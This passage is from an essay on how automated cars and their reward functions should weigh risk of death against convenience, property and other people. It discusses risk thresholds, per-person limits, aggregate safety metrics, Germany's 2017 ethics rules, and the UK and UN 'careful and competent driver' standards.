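If a parked car poses no risk, strict priority ranks parking above any trip with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a death, whether the passenger is going to a film or a hospital. If the car had to travel, it would accept a two-hour detour to reduce the risk by one in a trillion.

The objection is weaker if staying parked also creates risk. A passenger whose automated car won't move may drive the ten miles themselves, with about a one-in-10-million chance of a fatal crash. An agent that drives more safely than the passenger should then make the trip, even under strict priority. But a reward calculated from one vehicle's session normally omits what the passenger does instead. This argument also doesn't solve the problem of the detour.

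Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a similar problem for absolute moral rules. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose a moral theory absolutely forbids killing an innocent person but allows killing someone who is trying to kill others. Nobody knows whether this skier means to cause the avalanche, so the theory has to specify how likely that intent must be before shooting is allowed.

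In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer describes three ways to apply an absolute prohibition when harm is uncertain. If the prohibition applies at any probability of harm, almost every action is wrong. If it applies only when harm is certain, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to apply it only above some threshold of risk.

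### Thresholds and how they add up

A risk threshold lets the car set off, but risks that are each below the threshold can together exceed it. Suppose the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and two skiers threaten two separate groups. Each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is therefore permissible, but shooting both carries a 7.84 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the threshold.

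When limits and slack apply to each decision, a designer can change whether a route is allowed by changing what counts as one decision. If the limit is a risk of one in a billion at each junction, a car may drive through 50 junctions with a risk just under the limit at each, but the same route is forbidden if the limit covers the whole drive, because the total risk is almost 50 in a billion.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations despite these difficulties. Expected value also has a problem with small probabilities, since tiny chances of enormous stakes can dominate decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this problem and lists it as one for consequentialists as well. It matters less for a single car, because the number of people the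 car could kill is limited.

### Limits on the risk to each person

Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the risk from each action. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses such limits for industrial hazards. It treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

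Such a limit would be hard to meet in driving. If automated cars pass a pedestrian 50 times a day, that is 18,250 passes a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in a million, the average risk per pass must be below about one in 18 billion. If every pass saved a passenger five seconds, pricing the risk in money would allow a risk about 36 times higher. One car's data cannot show how much risk a pedestrian has already faced that year, so fleet operators and regulators would have to track the total.

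A personal limit solves the problem of the 50 junctions, because it applies to the total risk that one person bears. But it does not stop risks from adding up across people. If 60 million people each bear a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, about 60 of them die each year. A designer could reduce that number by using the limits to rule out policies that expose anyone to too much risk, and the price to choose among the rest.

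### Three trades inside one total

A single penalty total can hide at least three kinds of trade. One is convenience against life, as when a car risks its passenger's life to save that passenger five seconds. People make similar choices when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. The value of a statistical life is best suited to this case.

One person's risk can also be traded against another's. Suppose a car between a lorry and a cyclist can move 30 centimetres towards the cyclist. The figures in this table are invented.

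| Position | Risk of death to passenger | Risk of death to cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of lane | 5 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6 in a billion |
| Nearer the cyclist | 2 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 5 in a billion |

A score that counts every death equally favours moving over, because this lowers the total risk. But it also triples the cyclist's risk, and only the passenger benefits. A designer who objects to this needs a separate term or limit for each person, since changing the penalty for a death would not reverse the ranking.

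The last kind of trade is between many small harms and one grave harm. At the prices above, 510 million waits of five seconds count the same as one death. Critics of such sums object that no one who waits has a complaint remotely comparable to that of the person who dies. A defender can answer that each of them would have accepted beforehand a one-in-510-million risk of dying to save five seconds.

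That answer is convincing when the people who save time also bear the risk. If the delays fall on passengers and the deaths on pedestrians, the passengers' willingness to risk their own lives does not mean the pedestrians have consented. Whether many small benefits can justify a death therefore depends partly on who bears the risk.

### Better averages and negligent driving

The same issues arise when regulators decide whether to allow a fleet on the road. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that causing less harm overall than human drivers is not enough. A fleet could meet that standard and still drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend the act by pointing to twenty years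 of careful driving. Koopman and Widen think a computer driver owes others a similar duty of care.

An invented example shows how an average can hide such a shift:

| Deaths per billion miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 8 | 3 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The fleet reduces total deaths by 30 per cent but kills twice as many people outside vehicles. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

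So far, the best-known fleet, Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States, does not fit this pattern. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research in which Waymo reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. There were 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists, so risk does not appear to have moved from passengers to either group. The figures come from the operator, although in peer-reviewed work, and the distance is too short to conclude much about deaths.

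The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that delaying automated cars also causes deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared introducing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. The size of the benefit depends on how quickly the cars spread and improve. If automated cars drove a tenth of American miles with a fatality rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, they would prevent about 800 of some 40,000 road deaths each year.

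The two arguments are partly about different questions, since the lives saved are a reason to allow the fleet but do not excuse a particular car for running a red light. A regulator can allow the fleet and still make its manufacturer pay damages and fix the fault. The conflict is sharper when nobody can fix the fault without withdrawing the fleet, because human drivers would then take over and kill more people. In that case, enforcing the duty of care would lead to those extra deaths, and defending Koopman and Widen's position requires a reason to accept them.

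### Life before property in Germany

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a car in an unavoidable accident must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission also prohibited choosing between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features, and ruled out offsetting one victim against another. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021, Germany wrote the priority of human life into its road traffic law.

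The current CARLA driving score does not follow this order. Hitting one pedestrian on an otherwise clean route leaves 50 points, while hitting two static objects leaves about 45. An agent that must hit either one pedestrian or two lamp posts therefore scores higher by hitting the pedestrian.

The commission avoids the never-drive problem by applying the ranking only in emergencies. To allow automated cars at all, it asks that they cause less harm overall than human drivers do. It also says that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. That would protect a bystander on the pavement, but its implications are less clear for the cyclist beside the lorry, who is also taking part in traffic.

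### The careful and competent driver

British and international rules use an imagined human driver as the standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act dates from May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

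The government's ten principles are still a draft in late 2026. It published them in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft contains no numerical target. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a fleet meets such a target, police records do not cover every collision, and crash statistics become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle. The government instead proposes to assess how vehicles drive, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. It also considers a target of no collisions unrealistic, so the standard does not put safety strictly above everything else.

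The United Nations has a similar standard. According to *Automated vehicles*, its regulation on automated driving requires a system to be no less safe than a careful, competent person at the wheel. A UN forum approved two versions in June 2026, and their legal status differs:

| Version | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | adopted, but each country has to bring it into national law |
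| UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185 | pending until the end of January 2027 |

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the adoption of the global version. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that a country may decline to incorporate such a regulation if it gives its reasons in writing. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the other version, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

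Both versions rely more on audited safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on a pass mark, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will also have some freedom to interpret the standard. The UK has proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would let a manufacturer compare its system with either a model of a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours.

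A careful human driver also accepts some risk to save time, for example by passing parked cars at 30 miles per hour instead of 10. These standards allow such trades without stating a rate, so a designer who needs one for a reward has to estimate it, perhaps from how careful drivers behave.

The British draft does address trades between people. Under its sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The invented fleet that doubled deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would probably fail that test despite its lower total. The draft does not define "disproportionate", though, so it is unclear whether a fleet that raised those deaths from 2 to 2.1 per billion miles would fail too.
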